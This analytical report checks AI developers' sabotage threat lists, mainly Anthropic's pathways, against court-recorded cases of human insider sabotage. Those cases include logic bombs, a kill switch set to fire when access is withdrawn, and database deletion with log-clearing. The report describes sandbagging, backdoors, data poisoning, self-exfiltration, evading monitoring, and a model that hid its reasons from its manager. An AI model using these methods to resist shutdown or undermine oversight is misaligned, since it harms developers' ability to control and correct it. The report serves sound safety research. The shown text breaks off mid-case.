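# Testing AI sabotage threat lists against recorded cases of insider sabotage

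## What insider sabotage is and what the case record contains

Insider sabotage is the deliberate misuse of authorised access to damage, corrupt or block an organisation's work. The saboteur may be a system administrator who deletes the only copy of a program, or a technician who spoils a colleague's samples. Security practitioners have studied these saboteurs for decades, mostly to help employers spot them earlier.

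Companies that develop AI systems publish threat lists, which categorise the ways an AI system might sabotage the organisation using it. These lists reflect a worry about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system acts on aims or reasoning that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the categories on its list pathways. At least one developer argues that its list is sufficient. Cases of human sabotage can test such a claim, because courts and investigators have recorded in some detail what trusted people did to their organisations. If a recorded act fits none of the categories on a list, the list has a gap.

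### Who counts as an insider

Much of the definition of insider sabotage comes from two American institutions, CERT and CISA. CERT's insider threat centre, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected cases since 2001. CISA is the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) defines a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data, and who intentionally used or exceeded that access in a way that harmed the organisation's information, information systems or workforce. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* has a broader definition that covers anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources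 or knowledge of them, including a repair person with a badge and someone who only knows the business strategy.

For a comparison with AI, it is most useful to define an insider slightly more broadly than CERT does, as someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data, premises or decisions. Decisions belong in the definition because an adviser can do great damage through advice alone. Both institutions also write "has or had" access, which is sensible because many saboteurs strike after they have left, using passwords or knowledge from the job.

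### Sabotage, and what it is not

CISA describes sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. Its examples include damaging a building, contaminating a clean room, deleting code and failing to follow maintenance procedures. *Insider IT Sabotage*, a chapter of *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, defines its subject more narrowly, as incidents in which an insider uses information technology to direct specific harm at an organisation or an individual. One of its examples is a former system administrator who wiped out 18 months of cancer research that was never recovered.

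Related offences differ mainly in what the insider wants. A thief takes money or intellectual property. INSA, a US intelligence and national security association, defines fraud as altering or misusing an organisation's data for personal gain, a definition it adapted from CERT. A spy obtains confidential information to benefit someone else. Accidents involve no intent to harm, and CISA separates honest mistakes, such as mistyping an email address, from negligence, where the person knows the rule and ignores it.

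Sorting by aim suits an employer who hopes to recognise a motive in time, but it works less well for testing a threat list, because the same act can fall into two classes. A clerk who changes a record commits fraud if the aim is to collect money and sabotage if the aim is to hurt the company. The broader definition at the start of this section depends on what happens to the work, so a fraud that operates by corrupting a system also counts as sabotage. Spying that copies documents and leaves everything running does not count, unless the spy also distorts the organisation's decisions.

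### Where the cases come from

The best-known study, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), began as a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service. It examined 49 incidents of sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. The researchers found these incidents by searching news and court databases and the Secret Service's fraud investigations. The study included an incident only if the insider's main goal was to sabotage some aspect of the organisation or harm a particular person. Other reports in the series covered cases where the main goal was money or theft. Almost two-thirds of the affected organisations were in information and telecommunications.

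The researchers traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They read investigative files and court records, and interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies. They also spoke to one of the saboteurs. For each case, they then answered several hundred questions. Some files lacked answers, so each percentage covers only the cases with information on that point.

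In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer had built its network alone and resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server and bullied a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the firm dismissed him for abusive behaviour, dormant code deleted the last copy of the software. Dormant code, also called a logic bomb, is planted in a working system and does nothing until a set condition is met. The company estimated its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

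CERT's 2008 paper, *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak), aims to model how disgruntlement, discipline and access affect one another over time. It uses 30 of the 49 cases from the 2005 study, chosen because their files held enough information to show how events unfolded. The 49 cases came from a wider collection of roughly 150 insider incidents of all kinds. Because the 2008 paper reuses part of the same evidence, it adds little independent support where it agrees with the 2005 study.

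That wider collection grew into CERT's incident database. It held more than 700 cases by the time of the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012) and over 1,500 by 2018, when CERT's research still used only American cases. In the guide's seventh edition, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) put the total above 3,000 and report that the database includes only public incidents in which a court has convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Most of the cases involve fraud, theft or other conduct besides sabotage. Saboteurs most often modified critical data, with 135 incidents. They deleted critical data in 91 incidents, used denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, in 79, inserted malicious code in 42 and manipulated people in 35.

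Court records and official inquiries describe individual cases in depth. A judgment or an inquiry report can set out the sequence of acts, the access that made each one possible and the checks that failed, often after opposing lawyers have challenged the account. These records provide no total number of cases and follow no sampling rule, since each exists because a prosecutor, a litigant or a government pursued one case. However, percentages from the CERT studies cannot show whether a category on a threat list fits a particular act, so a single well-documented case is more useful for that purpose.

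### What the saboteurs had in common

The typical saboteur in the 2005 study was a former technical employee with a grudge. Keeney and colleagues found that 86% of the saboteurs held technical jobs and 59% were former employees or contractors. Of those who had left, employers had fired 48% and laid off 7%, while 38% had resigned. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of incidents, and 85% of the saboteurs had a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work.

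The two studies overlap on several further points, though they did not always measure the same thing.

| | Keeney and colleagues, 49 cases | Moore and colleagues, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Discontent | 57% seen by others as disgruntled | All had unmet expectations |
| Setback beforehand | 92% acted after a triggering event or events, most often losing the job | 97% had gone through one or more stressful events |
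| Worrying behaviour beforehand | 80% | 97% |
| Technical preparation | 27% took overt technical steps to set up the attack | 87% took technical steps that the organisation did not detect |

In the earlier study, 57% of the insiders had seemed disgruntled to other people, while revenge was established after the event as a motive for 84%. Even allowing for missing answers, about a quarter of the insiders wanted revenge without having seemed disgruntled to those around them.

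The 2008 figures are higher, perhaps partly because of how Moore and colleagues chose their cases. They needed files with plenty of information about the insider's conduct before the attack, and such files are more likely to exist where coworkers had noticed something. They also use "technical precursor" broadly, to cover everything from downloading hacking tools to failing to document software. They write that their comparison of cases does not support confident generalisation to a larger population.

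In 61% of the 2005 incidents, the insider used only simple means, such as ordinary user commands or a gap in physical security. Only 43% of the insiders still had authorised access at the time. Another 26% got in after leaving because nobody had switched off their access. Reported losses ranged from $500 to "tens of millions of dollars".

### How a case enters the record

A researcher can count an act of sabotage only after someone has noticed the damage, recognised it as deliberate, traced it to a person and let the matter become public.

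Most of the sabotage in the 2005 study was discovered because something broke. People noticed an irregularity in the information or the system in 63% of incidents, and the system failed in 42% (some incidents involved both). The people who discovered the sabotage were usually not security staff, and in about a quarter of incidents they included customers. Because a slightly wrong number in a research dataset is easier to miss than the loss of a billing system, the record probably underrepresents quiet corruption.

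Recognising intent is even harder when the harm consists of work done badly. CISA lists noncompliance with maintenance procedures as a form of sabotage and ignoring security updates as a form of negligence, but the two can look identical from the outside. One insider in the 2005 study stated his intent when he was told to take on a task he disliked, emailing his employer that he would do it "with very little effort and no attention to detail". However, his case was recorded because he deleted the company's billing system and two of its databases several weeks after resigning. If he had only done the task poorly, the episode would probably not have been recorded as sabotage.

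About three-quarters of the insiders tried to hide their identity, their actions or both, and investigators relied on system logs to identify 70% of them. Investigators sometimes failed on the first attempt. A laid-off developer defaced his former employer's website and sent its customers their own passwords, and the investigation did not identify him. Six weeks later he attacked again, resetting every password on the network and falsifying 4,000 prices. He faced prosecution only after the second attack.

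Many cases presumably go unreported. Keeney and colleagues say organisations stay silent because the damage is too small to justify a prosecution, the evidence is too weak, or the publicity would hurt them. In one case, a city employee who was passed over for promotion to finance director deleted files the day before the successful candidate started. The city let him resign, and no charges followed. The 2005 study included this incident, but the later database would exclude it because, as Gardner and colleagues describe, that database requires a conviction or a finding of liability.

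Ninety per cent of the insiders in the 2005 study faced criminal charges, and organisations notified law enforcement in 96% of incidents. Those numbers mainly reflect where the researchers looked. Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases "may or may not be representative" of incidents missing from the databases they searched, and the same limit applies to any test built on such cases.

### AI systems as insiders

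AI systems can be compared with insiders because organisations now give them credentials, let them write and run code, and act on their advice. A person with the same access would fall under an insider risk programme.

Paul Martin, a protective security specialist at Coventry University, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute raised the point in a January 2025 commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. They developed it in a longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025). There they define an insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and argue that the definition works for AI once "entity" replaces "person". They propose describing human and AI insiders by the same features, including how deliberate the harmful acts are, whether an outsider is directing them, how well the insider conceals them, how much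 legitimate access the insider has, and when the insider turns harmful. Most known human insiders turn harmful only after they join.

Martin and Mercer's examples of AI insiders are weaker than their argument. Several come from experiments, including one in which a language model traded on an inside tip and then hid its reasons from its manager. They cautioned that one can explain such behaviour without supposing that the model intended to deceive as a person would. They also thought it unsurprising that few cases had come to light, since nobody was looking for them.

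By June 2026, AI models' access to sensitive systems was far easier to document. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, notes that AI models are on the US military's classified networks, that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had reached more than 1.3 million users, and that defence and intelligence agencies use AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It also describes behaviour seen in tests using existing insider-risk terms. Tampering with a task or a system could be what CISA calls virtual sabotage, and a model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to outside computers could be committing theft or unauthorised disclosure.

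Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the official US frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel", which leaves AI models outside many insider risk programmes. In September 2026, CISA revised its main guide to insider threats for the first time in six years. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers people using AI to manipulate or deceive employees but does not treat AI systems as possible insiders.

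Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in an adversarial test need not carry over to real use. The strongest patterns in the human cases involve dismissal, revenge and worried coworkers, none of which has an obvious counterpart in a language model. Martin and Mercer observe that AI systems do not take out grievances against their managers. Human and AI insiders are much more alike in their access and methods. Deleting a database causes the same loss whoever does it, so a threat list can be tested on whether it includes the deletion without establishing the culprit's motive.

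## What the AI threat lists contain and how to test them

Anthropic has published the most detailed threat lists and revised them several times since October 2025. The categories have changed, and so has Anthropic's confidence that they are enough. Anyone testing the list against cases of human sabotage has to decide which version to use and determine what Anthropic claims about that version.

### From four abilities to eight pathways

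The earliest categories came from experiments in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether Claude models could carry out four kinds of sabotage when told to. In human decision sabotage, a model steers someone towards a bad decision without arousing suspicion. In code sabotage, it inserts errors into a software project without anyone noticing them. In sandbagging, it deliberately performs worse than it can, and the worry in 2024 was that a model might do this to hide a dangerous ability from its testers. In undermining oversight, a model assigned to check the work of other AI systems lets bad work through. Benton and colleagues concluded that light safeguards were enough for the models of the time.

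Researchers can measure these abilities in a laboratory without working out what damage they would lead to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) addressed that harder question a year later, setting out nine pathways for a model called Claude Opus 4. Each pathway is an intermediate event, such as a hidden weakness in Anthropic's code, that would make a later catastrophe more likely but is not itself a catastrophe.

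Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February for Claude Opus 4.6, has eight pathways and omits the one on leaks of confidential information. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had only six. Anthropic had given that model to a small group of customers, so it left out the two pathways that depend on use by outside organisations. It also replaced the word "sabotage" with "undermining". Both pathways returned in the August 2026 report, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The length of the list has therefore depended partly on who can use a model, as well as on what the model can do.

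Undermining oversight, one of the four original abilities, no longer has its own category. Some of the pathways clearly derive from each of the other three (decision sabotage, code sabotage and sandbagging), but undermining oversight appears only within other entries. Under the heading of training data in the April update, for example, Anthropic discusses a model that poisons the training of future monitoring systems.

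### What each pathway involves

Anthropic rates each pathway by frequency and complexity. Frequency is how often a model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe through that pathway, and complexity is how difficult the hardest single action would be.

Two of the pathways concern safety research at Anthropic. In diffuse sandbagging, the model repeatedly does slightly bad work, such as writing buggy code, reporting fake data, exploring unpromising ideas or giving a false answer when someone asks what is causing a bug. Each action is easy, but the model would need many of them, and it would have to avoid doing noticeably worse on safety work than on other work. Targeted sabotage relies on a few well-chosen actions, such as planting a very damaging bug or tampering with an important experiment to reverse its result. Anyone who saw such an action directly would recognise it as misaligned,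 and the main difficulty for the model is finding an important opportunity that nobody is watching.

A model could also insert backdoors into Anthropic's software, which are hidden weaknesses that later AI models could find easily and people could not. If it helps write the training data for the next model, it might poison that data so that the next model pursues some unwanted aim under certain conditions. It would need to add enough bad data to change the new model, but little enough to avoid an investigation.

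In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. It would then have to buy or steal computing power to keep running. In a persistent rogue internal deployment, the model stays on Anthropic's machines but runs without authorisation or oversight. If this lasts less than a few days, Anthropic treats it as targeted sabotage.

The remaining pathways involve organizations outside Anthropic. Claude might sabotage research and development at another company with the resources to train leading AI systems, using any of the methods above. It might also distort a major government's decisions by shaping the information and ideas that reach important officials. Anthropic thinks Claude would have to exert this influence across many separate conversations, without being blatant enough in any of them to raise concern.

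| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Strength of monitoring as a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate |
| Code backdoors for future models | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning of training data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Low | High | Moderate |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Weak |
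| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Decision sabotage in major governments | High | Moderate | Weak |

Leaks, one of the nine pathways in the October 2025 report, combined low frequency with low complexity, which no pathway in the table does. Anthropic (2025) observed that a model would need little sophistication to put documents it could already read onto the open internet. It judged leaks the least well controlled of the nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident. It also expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the others, because they would do so only by weakening Anthropic, which assumes that its own work makes AI safer on balance.

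Removing leaks from the list took away its only example of an act rated both rare and easy. Human insiders often commit such acts, and most of the incidents in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues involved only simple means. The ratings are compatible with that study because Anthropic is rating what a catastrophe would require, while most of the human saboteurs only wanted to hurt an employer. But a reader who took the ratings as a general guide to sabotage would expect it to be harder than it usually is.

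### What other organisations publish

Other organisations provide less detail to compare with a human case. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes sandbagging, undermining safeguards, autonomous replication and long-range autonomy among its areas for further research. It describes each briefly but does not explain how it could lead to harm. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the safety organisation Redwood Research have examined one threat in detail. Their paper, *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), considers how a developer could show that an AI agent working inside the company will not smuggle out sensitive data.

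Google DeepMind has tried to do without a list. Phuong and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim its developers don't share, only if it can act stealthily and understand its own situation. They conclude that if tests show a model lacks either ability, it is safe in this respect, whatever route to harm it might have taken.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, were surprised by this reasoning. Engineers of safety-critical systems normally list the hazards first and then argue about each one. DeepMind never establishes that every harmful route requires both abilities. An AI system might, for instance, cause harm by acting faster than its overseers can respond. The human record supports their objection, because someone who deletes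 a company's billing system knowing that everyone will notice by morning needs very little stealth.

Anthropic's eight pathways are therefore the best available list for the test. The wording here comes from the February report because that report describes each pathway at length and the August report has the same eight.

### Is the list sufficient?

A threat list is complete if it leaves out no important way of doing harm. Anthropic did not at first claim that its list was complete. In February, it called its eight pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would give reasonably high assurance overall. Under the heading "Other pathways", it wrote that many other routes to catastrophe exist and that the space of such risks is not deeply understood. It expressly declined to argue that its taxonomy was sufficient. It made the narrower claim that the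 eight pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. It repeated this claim in April.

That claim is hard to disprove, because almost any omitted act can be called similar to a listed one. The part about safeguards is easier to check. Leaving an act off the list does little harm unless the measures Anthropic describes would fail to stop it.

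An appendix to the February report explains how Anthropic chose its broad threat models, including sabotage. Anthropic looks for threats that combine large potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI clearly adds to the danger. It gives some extra weight to threats that arrive with little warning and to those whose study would help with others. It also compares each threat with history, and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. The human record is therefore relevant evidence by Anthropic's own criteria, but it is skewed towards methods that are easy to detect, so methods that are harder to detect may look rarer than they are.

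The outside evaluation organisation METR examined the nine-pathway version of Anthropic's list in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall, and found no significant fault with that step. But that list still included leaks, and the model under review often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. In 2026, METR reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

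In August 2026, Anthropic made the stronger claim. It divided the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned AI, after safeguards, into three parts:

total expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other routes + harm from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system has deliberately put into a model, for example by tampering with its training data. The first two terms cover misalignment that nobody intended. Claim 7 of the report is that the threat modelling is sufficient, or in effect that the middle term is low. Claim 8 is that the last term is also low.

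Anthropic analyses the first term much more closely than the middle one. It separates known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed, and misalignment that would appear across many situations from misalignment that would appear only in certain contexts. For each resulting category, it considers the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The risk is the product of the three. Nobody can analyse an undescribed route this way, so the case for a low middle term rests on judgement. Anthropic looked for other routes, and the eight cover those it could think of.

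Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. He considers the list "useful, and necessary, but not sufficient for the role it is assigned", because Anthropic treats ruling out the eight pathways as if it ruled out everything else. He borrows the idea of a held-out test set, which is a group of examples that researchers keep out of a system's development so that its score on them predicts how it will handle new ones. Anthropic designed its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about a ninth. He also finds many of the pathways almost cartoonishly villainous, and thinks models are more likely to do serious damage as a side effect of pursuing something else.

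The held-out argument seems right to me as a criticism of the evidence, though it does not show that the middle term is large.

Recorded cases of human sabotage are closer to a held-out set, because the saboteurs chose methods that worked against real employers and did not draw on an AI threat list.

The best reply to Mowshowitz is that the list is meant to cover only catastrophic harm. An AI model that wiped a small firm's accounts would do real damage without making a global catastrophe more likely, so leaving that case off the list would not be a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic monitors for anything that contributes to the eight pathways on the list, but it also monitors for deliberate sabotage of an assigned task, deception of users, weakened security and attempts to make AI systems harder to observe. He would add a category for behaviour that the monitor cannot explain.

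Given this reply, a recorded human act that fits no pathway refutes Claim 7 only if an AI model could use the same method to make a catastrophe more likely. Even if the act does not refute the claim, it shows a specific route for which Anthropic would need an argument.

### The nearest earlier test

Barrett and colleagues have made the closest comparison so far between an AI threat analysis and what security specialists know about human insiders. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI coding agent to write some of the software for its robots, which work alongside people. They then drafted a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more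 than one casualty.

The draft divides that risk allowance by cause, with half for harm involving human malice, which it leaves to a separate safety case, and a quarter each for honest mistakes and scheming by the agent. The allowance for scheming is therefore 1 in 40,000. A scheming agent could do harm through the code it writes for the robots or by acting directly on RobotCorp's own systems.

Barrett and colleagues compared this draft with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. Sabotage was a central risk in both. But the draft put little emphasis on the disclosure of commercial secrets, and it left out the possibility that the agent might be a malign influence on employees or make a malicious employee more skilled. It also left out an agent that gives an outsider access to the company's systems, because the authors had assigned misuse elsewhere.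 They write that in a real project, that choice might mean the company had picked the wrong risks to focus on. They concluded that the danger may come from an AI system and a person working together, whether or not the person realises it.

The draft also contained little about motivation, which the British guidance treats as a precondition of harmful behaviour, along with capability and opportunity. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the agent was misaligned and asked whether the company could contain it.

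Anthropic's list has some of the same gaps. It no longer includes a leak pathway. It mentions manipulation of staff, but mainly as a way for a model to explain away suspicious code or results, and it treats distorting decisions as a separate pathway only in governments. Anthropic's April threat model excludes intentional misuse, so it is unclear whether it covers cooperation between an AI model and a malicious person.

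The comparison is short, and it is between general guidance and an unfinished safety case for a hypothetical company. It can show which topics are missing, but only real cases can show whether a category fits what a particular saboteur did.

### The coding rule

No published study appears to have checked AI threat lists against a series of recorded cases. The rule below and the verdicts based on it are therefore new, and this report gives the facts of each case so that readers can dispute the verdicts.

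Six entries describe what happened: the insider's role and access; what the insider altered, destroyed or blocked; whether the harm took one act or many; whether the insider worked alone; the aim, as far as a court or inquiry established it; and how long the sabotage went unnoticed and how it came to light. Some of these correspond to Anthropic's own terms, so the number of acts can be compared with its frequency ratings, and the time to discovery with its reliance on monitoring.

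The seventh entry is the nearest AI category, found by replacing the person with an AI model that has the same access and does the same thing, then looking for a pathway whose published description fits. Six of the eight pathways are set inside Anthropic, so requiring the same setting would rule out nearly every human case for an uninteresting reason. Instead, the damaged work only needs a counterpart in the pathway. For example, falsified measurements in a hospital laboratory can be matched to falsified results in AI safety research. The insider's motive matters only if the pathway specifies a purpose, as the one about backdoors for future models does.

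Each case then receives one of four coverage verdicts:

- Named: a pathway describes the method, and the damaged work has a clear counterpart in it.
- Partly named: a pathway describes the method but ties it to a different purpose or kind of work, or describes only some of the steps on which the harm depended.
- Absent: no pathway describes the method, and the developer has not openly excluded it.
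- Left out on purpose: no pathway describes the method, and the developer has either excluded it openly, as Anthropic does with intentional misuse, or removed a category that used to cover it, as with leaks.

Three further rules keep the verdicts from being too easy to reach. A human case's small scale is not grounds for saying that a list deliberately excluded it. No insider on record has caused a global catastrophe, so every case would otherwise get that verdict. A general remark that other pathways exist does not count as naming any of them. Where the facts fit two verdicts equally well, the list gets the more favourable one, so that an "absent" verdict is stronger evidence of a gap.

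For any verdict other than "named", the next question is whether an AI model with access to an AI developer's or a government's systems could use the same method to make a catastrophe more likely. If it could not, the gap is irrelevant to Claim 7.

### A worked example: Omega Engineering

Timothy Lloyd ran the computer network at the New Jersey plant of Omega Engineering, which made measuring and control equipment for customers including NASA and the US Navy. He had worked there for about eleven years. According to the federal appeals court's decision in *United States v. Lloyd* (2001), Omega dismissed him on 10 July 1996. Three weeks later, the plant's file server failed to start, and the programs that ran its manufacturing machines were gone.

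Omega could not find its backup tapes. A data-recovery specialist who examined the server found a few lines of code that had lain dormant until a set date and then deleted the files. He also found similar test programs dated February, April and May, so Lloyd had been preparing for months before he lost his job. The facts closely match those of the case at an unnamed defence manufacturer in the study by Keeney and colleagues.

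A jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage in May 2000. The trial judge ordered a new trial after a juror said news about an unrelated computer virus had influenced her, but the appeals court restored the conviction. Lloyd received a 41-month prison sentence.

| Entry | Omega Engineering, 1996 |
|---|---|
| Role and access | Network administrator with full control of the server, dismissed before the damage occurred |
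| What he destroyed | The plant's production software, with no backup available |
| One act or many | One deletion after months of preparation |
| Alone or with others | Alone, although Keeney and colleagues describe a coworker who gave up the backup tapes under pressure |
| Aim | Revenge, after his standing in the company declined |
| Discovery | The damage was obvious when the server failed; the code came to light only in the investigation |
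| Nearest AI category | Targeted sabotage of safety research |
| Coverage verdict | Partly named |

Targeted sabotage is the closest category to Lloyd's case because it includes planting a very damaging bug through a few well-chosen actions. The backdoor pathway also involves hidden code, but that code is meant to give later AI models access, and Lloyd's code gave nobody access. On the shorter list by Benton and colleagues, the case is closest to code sabotage and would again be partly named.

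The case is rated below "named" because no pathway describes a model that removes the means of recovery before it causes damage. Lloyd's code did lasting damage only because no other copy of the software was available. The omission also affects Anthropic's argument, because Anthropic expects to be able to reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage if it catches the problem reasonably quickly. Omega learned of the deletion as soon as the server failed but could not reverse it.

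At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, whereas nobody seems to have checked Lloyd's code at Omega. But Anthropic reports that it reviews research code less consistently, and that most employees who use its coding agent let it change code without asking for approval each time.

An AI model could plausibly use Lloyd's method in a way that matters for Claim 7, for instance by destroying the records a developer needs to work out what an earlier model did. Its success would depend on who can delete the backups and whether an AI model ever has that permission as well as access to the originals.

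## Eaton, Opexus and San Francisco: sabotage when a worker is removed

Losing a job was the most common trigger for sabotage in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues, and Omega's server failed three weeks after the company dismissed Timothy Lloyd. Three later American cases also involved a worker's removal. At Eaton, a developer had written code that would lock everyone out if the company closed his account. At the contractor Opexus, two brothers deleted government databases through a login that still worked after their dismissal. In San Francisco, a network engineer left the network running but refused to hand over the only passwords.

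When AI developers retire a model or withdraw its access to a system, they are in a sense removing a worker. A misaligned model might have reason to prevent that, so a threat list should cover the ways it could try.

### Damage prepared in advance: Davis Lu

Davis Lu became a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, in 2007. Prosecutors did not name the company, but according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), local reporters identified it as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, Lu began sabotaging the company's network.

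By 4 August 2019, he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. He also deleted coworkers' profile files. His dormant "kill switch" code checked whether his account was still active and would lock out all users if it was not.

The code ran on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The Justice Department's two accounts differ on what triggered it. In the first, the company had put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. In the second, *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, the company had dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Both accounts date the end of his employment to October, which fits better with leave than with dismissal.

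Lu did little to disguise that he had written the code. Its name was short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory of user accounts. But he deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return his laptop, and he had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. Prosecutors concluded that he meant to hinder his colleagues' repairs.

The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The department did not say how long recovery took. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

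Lloyd's code at Omega was set to run on a particular date, whereas Lu's was set to run when his employer disabled his account. Employers normally disable a suspect employee's account to limit damage, but in Lu's case doing so caused the damage. Neither source suggests that Lu warned the company. Without a warning, such a trigger can punish an employer for removing someone but can't deter it from doing so.

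Anthropic's pathways partly name this kind of sabotage. The pathway on targeted sabotage includes planting a very damaging bug, and locking researchers out of their computers would clearly parallel what Lu did. The pathway on training data also involves hidden conditions, but those would affect how a future model behaves. Neither pathway describes code that does harm because someone has withdrawn the saboteur's access. That trigger matters at an AI developer, where withdrawing a model's permissions is an obvious first response to misbehaviour.

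### A gap in offboarding: the Akhter brothers

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Prosecutors did not name the contractor, but press reports identified it as Opexus. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation and had been sentenced to prison. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

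The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes the next hour almost minute by minute. The company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and his attempt to log in five minutes later failed. Muneeb found that he was still connected. At 4:56 he blocked other users from changing a government database and then deleted it. By 5:52 he had allegedly deleted about 96 databases, including one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. Many contained investigative files or records of freedom of information requests.

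At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. Prosecutors allege that the brothers used the tool whenever they did not know the commands they needed. That evening, Muneeb also copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission onto a USB drive.

Police arrested the brothers in December 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* (2026). The wire fraud charges concerned a separate scheme to use stolen passwords. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The department initially gave 9 September as his sentencing date. Its case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026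 but does not show which brother it is for.

The department's announcements do not mention a recovery time for the databases or any preparation for the deletions. The brothers may not have needed to prepare, since the company had removed one brother's access but left the other's in place for at least an hour.

Anthropic's list fits this case fairly well. Anthropic treats a rogue internal deployment that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage, and Muneeb took a few very destructive actions while inside his former employer's network without authorisation. The description of targeted sabotage mentions tampering with an experiment but not deleting records. However, the coding rule resolves close calls in the list's favour, so the verdict is "named".

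Copying the files would have fallen under the leak pathway that Anthropic has dropped. The copying does not affect the verdict, because theft alone is not sabotage.

### Open refusal: Terry Childs

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer for San Francisco's city government. In 2005, he began building FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that would connect most city departments to email, databases and the internet. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), which upheld his conviction, describes how he gradually became the only person who could run the network.

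Several engineers had administrative access at first. By the spring of 2007, only Childs knew the passwords, and the backup copies of the network's settings were no longer on a server his colleagues could use. His manager, Herbert Tong, discovered the problem in May, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away. Tong knew the city now depended on one man, but he did not confront Childs because he was under pressure to finish the network and feared Childs would retaliate by working less.

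Childs also made it harder to recover the network without him. He kept its settings in temporary memory, so restarting a device would erase them. In December 2007, a power failure at the city's Human Services Agency erased the settings there, and the agency's information security officer objected. Childs said he was protecting the settings from intruders and suggested disabling the password recovery feature instead. The officer and Tong agreed, and Childs then disabled it on the equipment in every department.

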